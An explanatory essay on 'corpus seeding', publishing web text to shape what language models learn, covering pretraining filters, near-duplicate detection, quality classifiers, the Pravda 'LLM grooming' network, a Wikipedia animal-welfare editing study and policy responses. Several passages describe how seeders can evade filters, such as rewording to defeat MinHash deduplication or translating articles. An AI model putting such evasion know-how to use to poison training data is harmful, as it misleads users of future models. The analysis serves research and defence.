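# When seeding AI training data becomes ordinary persuasion and public relations

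## What corpus seeding is and what a data filter can see

Corpus seeding means publishing text on the web at least partly so that it enters AI training data and changes what models say. To make a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a developer first gathers a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the open web. The developer then adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next word of that text well. Claims and phrasings that recur in the corpus tend to become more likely in the model's answers. Anyone who can put up a web page therefore has some chance, usually a tiny one, of influencing future models, and governments, companies and campaigners all have reasons to try.

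Developers pass web text through data filters before training on it. These are the rules and classifiers they use to choose which pages to keep, drop or give less weight. Many laboratories keep their filters secret, but several teams have described theirs in enough detail to show what information each stage uses.

### From web page to training text

A crawler is a program that fetches pages and follows their links to more pages. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation's public archive of crawled pages. No crawler can fetch everything, so Common Crawl ranks websites mainly by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when more sites link to a site directly or through a short chain of links. A site that no other site links to gets low priority. But links are a poor guide to quality. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) simulated a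 crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. When it chose sites by centrality, it collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as when it chose at random, depending on which classifier scored the pages. With perfect knowledge of each site, it collected 4 to 8 times as many as at random. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that many site owners refuse crawling by technical or legal means. A newspaper may do so, but someone who publishes in order to influence models will allow it.

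Software next reduces each fetched page to its main text. *CuraWeb* (2026), for example, stripped out headers, footers and advertising. This step blocks one cheap form of seeding. Graf and colleagues found that programmatic advertisements, which automated systems place on other people's pages, never reach the corpus because their content is missing from the plain text that the crawler saves. Extraction also discards information a careful reader would want, and is likely to remove a footer line naming a page's sponsor. According to *CORTEX* (2026), the widely used extraction tool Resiliparse does not reliably keep a page's publication date, and only one of the five pipelines compared there extracts such metadata at all.

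The next filters are crude rules. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is among the fullest public accounts of this process. It describes starting with 252.6 billion documents and dropping pages that came from blocked addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or internal repetition, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English. That left 38.8 billion. Because such rules respond to surface form, they can also remove honest text that looks unusual. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the usual thresholds would have removed 80 to 88% of the mathematics, code and science text its developers had kept.

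Duplicate removal is the one stage that compares pages with each other. Exact copies are easy to find, and they are most of the web: in Olmo 3's case 67% of the remaining documents. For near-copies the usual method, MinHash, breaks each page into short overlapping word sequences and estimates how many of them two pages share. The measure is the Jaccard similarity,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of sequences found in both pages divided by the number found in either. Take two pages of 400 sequences each. If they share 350, the similarity is 350/450, or 0.78, and a filter that looks for pairs above 0.75 (the setting Olmo 3 used for academic PDFs) removes one of them. If someone rewrites the second page so that only 40 sequences survive, the similarity falls to 40/760, about 0.05, and both pages stay, although they make the same argument. Among near-copies from the web, the Olmo 3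 team kept whichever page the crawler had fetched most recently, regardless of who wrote the text first.

The remaining pages get a quality score. Olmo 3's classifier learned to favour pages that resemble chatbot conversations and answers from ELI5, a forum for simple explanations, over a sample of ordinary web text. Reflection AI had a strong language model judge several hundred thousand pages against a handwritten prompt, then trained a small classifier to reproduce those judgments with less compute. It sorted English web text into twenty tiers and kept the top nine, which held 45% of the text that had reached this stage. In both cases, a high score means that a page looks like good explanatory writing, which a skilled publicist can also produce, and not that the page is true.

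Last, developers decide how often the model sees each text. The Olmo 3 team repeated its best-scoring web pages up to seven times, and Reflection AI repeated its own up to about twice, so a high-scoring page is not only included but also given more influence. The Olmo 3 team added Wikipedia as a separate source, using a copy from March 2023, so its articles did not have to compete with web pages on quality scores. Yet Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied only 0.04% of the final mix, which used about two thirds of the text available from them. Their text gets in easily, but the extra weight goes mainly to high-scoring pages from the general web.

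This process doesn't take into account who paid for a page, why its author wrote it, or whether that author was acting together with others. Ostendorff calls the usual quality signals "content-internal", meaning that they come from the text alone. The exceptions he finds in working pipelines are lists of blocked domains and starting lists drawn from social networks. He cites 2007 work on web spam in which link patterns identified spam better than content alone. His own analysis shows that roughly half of the variation in page scores lies between websites, so a few pages from a site give a fair idea of the rest. A filter that judged whole sites would therefore have more information than one that judges single pages, but it would still lack information about who had paid for the content.

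### A scale from spam to advocacy

Suppose a company wants to dam an imaginary river, the Arle, and it and its supporters want future chatbots to speak well of the plan. They could do this in several ways.

| Step | Invented example | Could present filters plausibly catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied spam | The company posts one paragraph of praise on 4,000 pages. | Yes. Duplicate removal leaves one copy at most. |
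| Machine-written site network | A contractor runs 300 imitation local-news sites on which a language model rewrites the same story every day. | In part. Block lists and near-copy matching catch careless networks. |
| Paid placement | The company pays a travel blogger for an article on the future lake, and the blogger keeps quiet about the fee. | Rarely, unless the same article runs on many sites. |
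| Openly sponsored site | The company publishes "Arle Dam Facts" under its own name. | Rarely, if the site is well written. |
| Volunteer campaign | Forty residents agree to write sourced articles on flood control, partly so that chatbots will learn from them. | No. |
| Newspaper essay | A hydrologist argues for the dam in a regional paper. | No. |

The last column is a judgement based on the features described above, since nobody has run these six cases through a pipeline. The steps are ordered roughly from what almost everyone would call abuse to what almost everyone would call speech. The order does not reflect accuracy, since the spam could be right about the dam and the hydrologist wrong.

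The missing facts matter most in the middle of the scale. A reader would treat the blogger's article and the company's site differently, because the company admits its interest and the blogger hides one. If the admission is in a footer, extraction removes it, and in both cases the filter receives a fluent page in favour of a dam. The contractor's network and the residents' campaign also each produce many pages from a single plan. Duplicate removal could expose the plan only if the pages shared wording, and forty people writing in their own words share very little wording.

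A seeder who wants to escape the filters therefore has an incentive to move towards original writing, better sources and links that other people give freely. Convergence is the point at which a filter detects the same features in seeded text and ordinary advocacy (open persuasion, including campaigning and public relations). Beyond that point, making the filter stricter removes both.

### Where the phrase "LLM grooming" came from

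Much of the public discussion calls corpus seeding "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model. The phrase comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation. The group examined Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin sites so awkward to use that the researchers judged automated crawlers to be its most likely audience. They described a technique of mass-producing the same narratives and duplicating them across many sites. They said its malign intent distinguished it from ordinary search-engine optimisation, the practice of getting pages noticed by search engines.

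Only the lower steps of the scale fit that description. Copied spam and machine-written networks involve mass duplication, but nothing the residents or the hydrologist do resembles it. Malign intent could accompany any step, even a newspaper essay, but no filter can detect it. The American Sunlight Project added that outsiders did not know whether developers removed duplicates from their data. *Olmo 3*, *CuraWeb* and Reflection AI all report removing them on a huge scale, so grooming in its original form has to get past the stage best equipped to stop it. Translation can partly avoid this, since versions of an article in two languages share almost no word sequences.

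### Text a model learned and text a chatbot looked up

Many reported cases of chatbots repeating planted claims involve no training. Most popular chatbots can search the web. When a user asks a question, the software runs a search and gives the model text from some of the results to use in its answer. The text affects that answer but does not change the model. Text in training data takes longer to have an effect, because the page must first be crawled, filtered and trained on, but the effect lasts as long as people use the model, and usually no citation points back to the page. The defences also differ, because data filters control what a model learns, while search rankings largely control what a chatbot looks up.

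One audit shows how easily the effects of seeded training data can be confused with those of live search. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots connected to search engines, and collected 416 answers from Britain and Switzerland on a single day in April 2025. Five per cent of the answers supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, almost always in reply to prompts about obscure claims that reputable outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had probably fallen into "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable material, rather than been successfully groomed. This is persuasive for the cited pages, because a live link suggests that the chatbot looked the page up. The audit is weaker evidence about training, because it used only 13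 prompts and a false claim without a citation could have come from either training data or search.

Evidence about training has to come from the corpora, or from models that researchers train themselves. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, but that is before filtering. Corpus seeding here concerns the text that remains afterward. Looked-up text matters mostly because it can be confused with training text, and because the same article can be both looked up and trained on.

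When a seeding campaign has original writing, real readers and links that others chose to give, a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove other people's advocacy. Views differ on what developers should do about such campaigns. One view is that they are advocacy, and developers should treat them like any other attempt to persuade. Another is that developers should still exclude campaigns that hide their coordination or who funds them, and text published mainly for machines, however well written it is. A more modest position is that defenders should aim for cost parity, meaning that seeding costs at least as much as honest persuasion with the same effect, and accept whatever influence remains.

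## The view that well-made seeding is ordinary advocacy

The argument that careful seeding is ordinary advocacy starts with how seeders respond to filters. When developers remove copies, the contractor whose 300 imitation news sites praise the Arle dam has a language model reword every article. When developers score pages for quality, the contractor replaces thin articles with ones that explain flood control clearly and cite engineering reports. If developers then favour sites that respected sites link to, the contractor needs articles that an angling club or a local historian would choose to link to. If they also look for evidence of human readers, it has to publish something that people near the Arle want to read.

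Each defence takes away a feature that was easy to fake, and the seeders who remain have replaced it with something harder to fake. Eventually they have earned signals, meaning links, readers, citations and editorial acceptance that other people give freely. The contractor now runs a local publication with an audience and uses it to argue for a dam. Campaign groups and public relations firms did the same long before language models existed. On this view, developers should keep the contractor's publication in the training data, as they would the residents' sourced articles.

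This works only if seeders respond to stricter filters by improving what they publish and if earned signals are hard to fake. Both assumptions are open to dispute.

### An old joke about spam

The web comic xkcd made the same argument as a joke in October 2010. In the strip "Constructive", a website asks would-be commenters to rate other comments as constructive or not, then has other users rate theirs. Someone asks what will happen when spammers build bots that write constructive, helpful comments, and the reply is that the system will have done its job. *Just add "intelligent" and "informed" …* (Liberman, 2010), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, also quotes the strip's hover text, in which a speaker starts to worry about people who are too bad at writing helpful comments to join, then realizes that keeping them out would be a gain too.

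A commenter on Liberman's post replied that spammers would train their bots to rate other bots' comments as constructive, and that the system would then collapse. The web equivalent is a ring of sites that link to and praise each other. The joke therefore works only while the people giving the ratings are independent of the people seeking them.

The test in the strip also differs from a data filter in what it measures. The website's owners want helpful comments and ask people whether comments are helpful, so a bot that passes has given them what they wanted. A developer wants text that is accurate and reasonably balanced, but the usual classifiers give high scores to clear explanation, so a dam publicist's text can pass and still be false or one-sided. That is equally true of the hydrologist's newspaper essay, so the two still deserve the same treatment, but the developer has less reason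 than the website's owners to be pleased when a text passes.

The history of spam gives only mixed support to the idea that filters make spammers better. According to Scientific American's *Spam*, email filters cannot be very strict because losing one real message can hurt a user far more than spending a few seconds deleting an unwanted one. Spammers took advantage of this by sending "litspam", messages padded with scraps of literature, which made the mail look statistically more like honest writing but no more useful. Blog spammers similarly needed comments that looked plausible and did not repeat across many sites. Some responded with the garbled prose collected in The Week's *11 spam comments that look like drunk thesauruses*. In a comment on Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity* (2010), a reader suggested that an arms race may well lead prey to have more offspring instead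 of smarter ones, as fish survive by laying many eggs.

Language models have weakened that evidence, because fluent writing now takes almost no effort. In the comments on *sneaky spam in conversational replies to blog posts* (2026), one reader called some of the new spam "pretty good" because it was more conversational, and another thought reality was getting closer to the strip. The first reader still expected such comments to promote something specific. The spam now resembles ordinary conversation in form, which is all a text-based filter can use, but its purpose hasn't changed.

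### The most that any filter can separate

Statistics gives the convergence argument its exact form. Call the share of seeded pages that a filter removes its catch rate, and the share of honest advocates' pages that it removes its false-positive rate. Then for every possible filter,

catch rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(S, A).

Here S is the distribution of seeded pages, A is the distribution of honest advocacy, and TV is the total variation distance between them. In words, this distance is the largest gap that any rule could open between the share of seeded pages it removes and the share of honest pages it removes, using only the features available to it. It is 0 when the two groups look identical and 1 when no page could belong to both. To calculate it, take each possible set of features x, find the difference between how often x occurs in the two groups, add up the differences and halve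 the total:

TV(S, A) = ½ Σ |S(x) − A(x)|.

Suppose that a filter has nothing to go on but a quality tier for each page, and that the tiers divide up like this:

| Tier | Honest advocates | Seeders |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 25% |
| Good | 50% | 50% |
| Excellent | 30% | 25% |

The differences are 5, 0 and 5 percentage points, so the distance is half their sum, or 0.05. Removing every plain page catches 25% of the seeders and discards 20% of the honest advocates. To catch 30% of the seeders, a developer must also remove a tenth of the good pages, which raises the share of honest advocates discarded to 25%. No other way of using the tiers can do better, because whenever the distance is 0.05, catching 30% of seeders means discarding at least 25% of honest advocates.

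*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) derives the bound from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart that is much older than chatbots. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) applied it to detecting machine-written text and showed that its version of the bound is tight, meaning that a detector reaches it exactly in some cases. In that version, the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text higher than a random human one is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. At a distance of 0.05, this limit is about 0.549, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

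The limit is tighter because honest advocates don't all write alike. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) considers a university that wants no student to face more than a 1% risk of false accusation. If even one student's writing is within 0.05 of the machine's, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-written essays. If a developer promised every honest advocate the same protection, the limit would depend on the advocate who writes most like the seeders, probably a skilled professional or a well-trained volunteer.

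Because seeding is rare, filtering also removes many more honest pages than seeded ones. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 95% of machine-written essays and 95% of human ones. If only 1% of essays are machine-written, about 84% of the essays it flags are human-written. Applied to 10,000 advocacy pages, of which 100 are seeded, the filter from the table removes 30 seeded pages and 2,475 honest ones.

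A filter that relies on polish can also hurt the wrong people. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English writers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. After ChatGPT had enriched the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%. A seeder with a budget can buy that sort of improvement more easily than a volunteer can. Yet detectors can do much better in a narrow setting. Schnell also cites a study in which Jiang and colleagues separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly within one standardised exam.

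The bound doesn't determine the distance between seeded pages and honest advocacy, and none of these papers measures it. They compare human text with machine-generated text or images. The distance must be close to 1 for copied spam. The claim that it shrinks towards 0 as seeders improve is a prediction about their behaviour, and the figure of 0.05 is only an illustration.

The distance also increases when the filter can judge many texts from one source together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that it then approaches 1 exponentially as the number of texts grows. In the table's example, a batch of 100 independently drawn pages would raise the distance from 0.05 to about 0.5, and a batch of 1,000 would raise it to about 0.97. This is a gap in the convergence argument, but using it requires knowing which pages come from one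 source, and that information usually isn't in the text.

### A volunteer campaign on Wikipedia

The closest real counterpart to the residents of the Arle valley is the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers who add sourced passages on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles, including those on restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) used three methods to study how the group's 125 tracked edits, on 115 pages, influence language models.

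One method, TrackStar, compares gradients. A gradient is the direction in which training on a piece of text would change a model's internal numbers. TrackStar gives a document a high score for a question when their gradients point in similar directions. The team found 31 articles that had both a clearly separate animal-welfare passage and a comparable passage on another subject, such as company history, and drew 36 pairs from them. They scored these passages on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people. The group's animal-welfare passages took 68% of the top five places for the animal-welfare questions and 52% for the others. Chance would give 50%.

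This is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds. A passage about hens should match a question about hens no matter who wrote it, and the comparison passages were about other things. In addition, TrackStar measures similarity, so it cannot show that an edit changed a model.

MAGIC, the second method, comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It estimates how much worse a model would do on a question if one document had been missing from its training. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a still smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, giving it extra training on 118 of the group's passages and 118 random chunks of other Wikipedia text. They did this with the documents in five different orders. Every time, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions were all the group's edits. For the other questions, only four to six of the top ten were, about what chance would produce. The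 team concludes that the edits had no effect on unrelated questions, but their figures show a small difference there too, statistically significant in four of the five runs.

Edits with specific, dated facts had the most influence. Passages that regularly ranked near the top included one about a supermarket's cage-free commitment for 2027 and one about a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, which also included a charity's criticism of the group's slow progress. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank high.

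For the third test, the team fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the 118 animal-welfare passages and another on the 118 control passages. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words. On the animal-welfare text, the model trained on the group's edits scored 8.4, 32% lower than the control model's 12.4. The original model scored 11.9. On the control text, the control model scored 11.4 and the model trained on the group's edits scored 16.1.

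In the abstract, Brazilek and colleagues call the animal-welfare text in this test "held-out", which would mean that the model had not trained on it. But they describe training one model on all 118 animal-welfare passages and the other on all 118 control passages, then testing both models on "both text sets", and they mention no passages kept back. They therefore seem to have tested each model on text it had trained on. Some of the improvement could come from memorising particular sentences, and the result can't show how the model would treat new writing about animals.

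The study has no control text on animal welfare by other authors, as the team acknowledges, so it is unclear whether the group's choice of facts and framing mattered or whether any text on the subject would have had the same effect. The team also measured how well models predict text, not what chatbots tell users. A model could become better at predicting sentences about caged hens without becoming more sympathetic to hens. Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and the paper discloses that its authors are affiliated with animal-welfare research organisations. These ties don't justify rejecting the measurements, but they are a reason to want a replication by people with no stake in the result.

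Brazilek and colleagues go further and argue that the 125 edits have "already shaped" how the largest commercial models handle animal welfare. They reason that a bigger corpus dilutes the edits only two to five times, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and models may see it several times. This estimate assumes that the small model's original training used about one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). But they measured the effects after fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of which were their own edits. The edits would be far more diluted in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

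Not every developer gives Wikipedia extra weight. The Olmo 3 team gave extra weight to high-scoring web pages instead, and their 2023 copy of Wikipedia could not contain later edits. Brazilek and colleagues also argue that news reports and charities' publications elsewhere in the corpus reinforce the edits. That is plausible, but it means a model could have learned much of the same material without the edits.

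So the study supports a modest claim, that a small model trained on a high concentration of these edits becomes better at predicting them. The kind of campaign it describes matters more to the advocacy view. Brazilek and colleagues say that the edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's policies, and they treat influence on models as a second effect of editing that also serves readers. They then recommend several hundred more edits, partly for that second effect. A volunteer who follows this advice is seeding a corpus, while one who adds the same paragraph purely for readers is not. Because the two edits are identical, no filter that works from text could remove one and keep the other.

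### How the edits fare under Wikipedia's rules

A data filter can examine only the text, but Wikipedia's editors can also look at an article's history, check its sources and question its author. Their rules are therefore a useful test of whether a campaign like this one counts as legitimate.

Wikipedia requires articles to represent fairly, and in proportion, the significant views that reliable sources have published, and it aims to inform readers, not influence them. A commenter under *advocates can influence llm values by editing wikipedia*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, objected that Wikipedia is not supposed to be "a propaganda tool". Others replied that the group cites reliable sources and avoids personal opinion, and that its additions can make an article more balanced. One pointed out that the Wikipedia article on Assured Food Standards, a British food-certification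 scheme, documents abuse of animals on certified farms. That commenter could not confirm that the group had written the passage, but thought the article would be less representative without it.

Accurate, well-sourced text can still break the rule on undue weight, under which an article shouldn't give a minor aspect of its subject more space or prominence than reliable sources do. Whether three paragraphs about hens belong in an article about a restaurant chain depends on how much of the serious coverage of that chain concerns hens, so an editor has to judge each article separately. Brazilek and colleagues report that the group's edit made up most of the article on some of the 115 pages. That would be natural in an article about an animal-welfare committee but probably a breach in one about a supermarket. The team says that the edits survived standard editorial review, which is some evidence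 in the edits' favour, but it didn't measure the balance of any article. The rule also applies only within each article. If 115 articles each gain a fair paragraph about animals and nobody adds equally fair paragraphs about food prices or farm jobs, a model may learn an emphasis that no single article shows.

Wikipedia's neutrality rule may also limit how far such editing can move a model, because editors should remove moral judgements that an article states as fact. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) tested models' behaviour on animal welfare and found that training text with evaluative and moralised framing shifted models more than concrete sensory description of the same scenarios. Brazilek and colleagues found the most influence in specific, dated facts, but they measured prediction rather than behaviour, so the results don't directly conflict. If moralised language does move models more,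 an advocate who keeps to Wikipedia's rules has to avoid the more effective kind of text.

Other Wikipedia rules concern coordination. One covers canvassing, which means alerting selected editors in order to tip a discussion. Another prohibits recruiting people to the site to influence its decisions, which its editors call meatpuppetry. One LessWrong commenter warned that the group would break this second rule if its goal were to influence decisions on Wikipedia. Another replied that the rule covers bringing supporters into a dispute or vote, not inviting people to improve a set of articles. The second reading seems to fit adding sourced passages better. Either rule would apply if members arrived together to defend a passage that other editors wanted to remove.

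Wikipedia has dealt with an organised group of this sort before. In January 2022 its Arbitration Committee, the volunteer panel that settles the site's hardest disputes, opened a case involving Guerrilla Skepticism on Wikipedia, a group of editors associated with the scientific-skepticism movement. According to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2022), the question was whether the group's activities, often conducted out of public view and off the site, amounted to conflict-of-interest editing. In March, according to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noticeboard (2022), the committee advised the group to establish a visible presence on Wikipedia, such as its own project page, which it said would increase transparency and reduce suspicion. The committee didn't treat organised editing for a cause as illegitimate in itself. Brazilek and colleagues don't mention whether the Pro-Animal Wikipedians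 have such a page.

Wikipedia has additional rules for paid editing. Under its paid-contribution disclosure policy, people who receive or expect payment for their edits must name their employer, client and affiliation, and those who cannot do so may not edit. According to the conflict of interest guideline, compensation includes goods and services as well as money, and paid advocacy is a problem because it "invariably reflects the interests of the client or employer". The study describes the group as volunteers who need no budget beyond their time, so the payment rule wouldn't normally apply to them. It would apply to an animal charity's employee who edited as part of the job, and to someone the Arle dam company paid to edit.

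On the available evidence, the campaign looks compatible with Wikipedia's rules if its members keep each article in proportion and work openly. A developer who excluded these edits would be rejecting text that human editors had left in place, and those editors had far more information than any data filter would.

### Whether intent makes a difference

Someone could accept all this and still say that a seeder has a different purpose. The hydrologist wants to convince newspaper readers, while the seeder wants to change an AI model's answers to people who will never see the original text.

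But advocates also intend to influence people, often through someone else. A press officer writes a release hoping that journalists will repeat its wording. A campaign group publishes a briefing for a minister's adviser so that its argument will appear in the minister's speech. The final audience may not know where the words came from. If intending to influence people indirectly made text illegitimate, much of ordinary public relations would be illegitimate too.

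A narrower rule might exclude only writers who have AI models in mind, but many of them will have mixed motives. If the hydrologist has read the Wikipedia study and hopes that chatbots will also learn from her essay, the essay is still the same and serves newspaper readers just as well. As more people learn that public writing reaches models, more advocates will have that hope, and a rule against it would mostly penalise the well informed. Developers would also need evidence of each writer's intentions.

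This reply is strong for a campaign that acts openly and has real readers, but weaker for a page that no human is likely to read, since a press officer's release at least has to convince a journalist. The reply also doesn't excuse concealment. Public relations firms have sometimes hidden their role, as Bell Pottinger did when it edited Wikipedia articles about its own clients, which the press exposed in 2011. This was common enough in the trade to need a rule against it, so pointing to advocates who do the same is a poor defence of a seeder who hides who is paying.

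## The view that concealed or machine-directed campaigns should still be excluded

Suppose the contractor working for the Arle dam company meets the standards of stricter filters, with articles that are accurate, well written and full of citations to engineering reports. Many people would still object if they learned that the company had secretly paid for all 300 sites, that each site posed as a separate local paper, or that hardly anyone in the valley read them. These objections are to how the campaign works, so they would stand even if every sentence were true. People who hold this second view conclude that developers should keep such campaigns out of training data, even if that means looking for evidence outside the text.

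### Why good writing may not be enough

Hidden sponsorship matters because readers take into account who paid for an article. Someone who knows that the dam company paid for one will wonder what it leaves out, such as the farms that the lake would flood. If the company hides the payment, readers will trust the article as if it came from someone with no stake in the dam. The article can mislead them even if every statement in it is true, since the company can choose which facts to include. Models may or may not make a similar adjustment, but neither models nor people can do so when they can't identify the sponsor.

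False independence, where one organisation speaks through many apparently separate sources, exploits people's tendency to treat each source as separate evidence. Suppose a reader gives even odds that the dam would prevent floods, and thinks an independent report saying so is twice as likely to appear if this is true as if it is false. One report moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, and ten independent reports double them ten times, to 1,024:1. Ten reports from one contractor justify odds of at most 2:1, so a reader who mistakes them for independent reports ends up far too confident.

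Training doesn't involve this calculation. Repetition in a corpus affects a model's answers, so ten rewordings of one claim could have much the same effect as ten witnesses. On this view, excluding a covert network extends duplicate removal from close copies to reworded ones.

The objection to machine-directed text, which is published mainly for crawlers and models, is that it escapes scrutiny. The hydrologist's newspaper essay can draw an angry letter from a farmer, and a misleading leaflet can draw a reply from the other side. Opponents are unlikely to notice a page that only crawlers fetch. Its claims reach the public later in a chatbot's answer, with no author to challenge and without the sponsor having had to persuade anyone first.

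### Judging conduct instead of content

Researchers on disinformation met a similar problem on social media, where a deceptive campaign could consist entirely of harmless posts. In *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, Camille François (2019), then at the network-analysis company Graphika, proposed that platforms and regulators should assess actors, behaviour and content separately. An actor is manipulative if it knowingly runs a deceptive campaign while hiding its identity or aims. Behaviour is deceptive if it makes a few people look like many, for example with automated accounts or paid engagement. Some content, such as incitement to violence, is harmful in itself, but companies find content the hardest of the three to judge fairly.

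The contractor's network has acceptable content but fails on behaviour, because it makes one office look like 300 newsrooms. It also fails on actors if the dam company hides its role. The forty residents pass on content, behaviour and actors if they are open about their agreement. Two campaigns can therefore deserve different treatment even when their articles are nearly identical.

Facebook, now Meta, built its enforcement around what it called "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". In 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher, then its head of cybersecurity policy, described this as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. He said the company removed such networks for their deception, not for what they posted. Later company reports narrowed the definition to efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. In 2024 Meta removed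 one such network linked to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm. Michigan Public (2024) reported DFRLab's finding that the network's fake accounts mostly interacted with other fake accounts, and Meta's statement that it had deleted them before they gained traction with real people.

The legal scholar evelyn douek criticised the term as vague in a 2020 Slate article, *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* Political campaigning is coordinated by nature and rarely wholly candid, so much depends on how a company applies the term, and outsiders can do little to check. In June 2020, for example, TikTok users claimed to have reserved seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa with no intention of going. They coordinated and misled the organisers, yet many people saw it as a prank or a protest. The later emphasis on fake accounts gives Meta a firmer test but limits the rule to places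 that have accounts.

Meta can see which devices and addresses its users log in from, but a developer filtering crawled pages has only the pages. On the open web, a person may lawfully run several sites under several names. AI companies do see some behaviour when seeders use their chatbots to write the text. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, described a case involving an Israel-based think tank that used real researchers' names. OpenAI could act on that without judging anyone's opinions. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls for AI laboratories to report such threats regularly, as social media companies do, so that other companies can act on them. Teams that build training corpora could use these reports to decide which sites to block.

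Public relations has rules on concealment, but none of the three main professional bodies in the United States and Britain appears to have ruled on campaigns to change AI answers. The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) tells members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent, and its code of ethics lists front groups as an example of improper conduct. The PRSA's AI guidance, first issued in 2023, deals mainly with how practitioners use AI tools. The code would allow "Arle Dam Facts" but not the travel blogger's secret fee.

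Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR) addressed a closer case in its 2012 guidance on Wikipedia, which advised members to suggest changes on the discussion page rather than edit articles about their clients directly. The principle that paid advocates should go through independent people to change a shared reference work is hard to apply to training data, because crawlers have no discussion page. The Public Relations and Communications Association (PRCA), also British, expelled Bell Pottinger in 2017 over a campaign in South Africa, mainly because it was likely to inflame racial tension, but an expulsion doesn't bind anyone outside the association.

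### Google's purpose test

Google has the closest thing to a working rule against machine-directed publishing. Its spam policies define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. In May 2026 the company added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its examples. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* prints the old and new versions together, and the old one mentioned only deceiving users and manipulating the systems into ranking content highly.

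Google's rules on links show how the test works. Google treats a link as spam if someone created it "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings". Its examples include buying links for ranking purposes, excessive "link to me and I'll link to you" exchanges, and paid articles whose links pass on ranking credit. But Google accepts that paying for links is a normal part of advertising, and it permits paid links if the publisher marks them in the page's code with an attribute such as "sponsored". This tells Google how to treat the link and is invisible to ordinary readers.

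Suppose the dam company pays the travel blogger for an article that links to its site. Google treats the link as spam if it lacks the mark, but has no objection to it if the mark is there, even when the article and fee are the same. Google can therefore infer the company's purpose from whether it accepts the mark. The company loses nothing by accepting it if it wants to reach the blogger's readers, but loses what it paid for if it wants a higher ranking. The weakness is that Google first has to find out about the payment, because an unmarked paid link looks like one that the blogger chose to give.

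Google's rule on "scaled content abuse" also depends on purpose. It covers many pages generated mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users, whether people or software wrote them. One example is creating multiple sites to hide the scale of the operation, which describes the contractor's 300 papers well. But the rule typically concerns unoriginal pages with little or no value to users. A contractor whose articles explain flood control clearly could argue that they help anyone who finds them. Many publishers want both readers and rankings, so a reviewer applying the rule has to decide which they want more.

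These policies apply only to pages in Google's search service, not to training corpora, which have no widely used equivalent of the "sponsored" attribute. A publisher can refuse AI crawlers, and a sponsor who wanted only human readers would lose nothing by doing so. But requiring sponsors to refuse them would go too far for anyone who thinks that advocates who act openly may also try to inform models.

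### The Clock Tower X campaign

The Israeli government's paid campaign in the United States is a hard case for this view because its purpose and sponsor are on public record. Israel's earlier contractor, SKDKnickerbocker, planned to spread automated pro-Israel posts on social media. According to Shaw (2025), in *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*, the firm denied carrying out the plan and ended its $600,000 contract. On 18 September 2025 a new firm, Clock Tower X, registered as Israel's agent under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). This 1938 law requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments in the United States to register and file their contracts. Brad Parscale, a campaign manager for Trump in 2020, runs the firm. His immediate client is Havas Media Germany, part of a French advertising group that works for the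 Israeli government.

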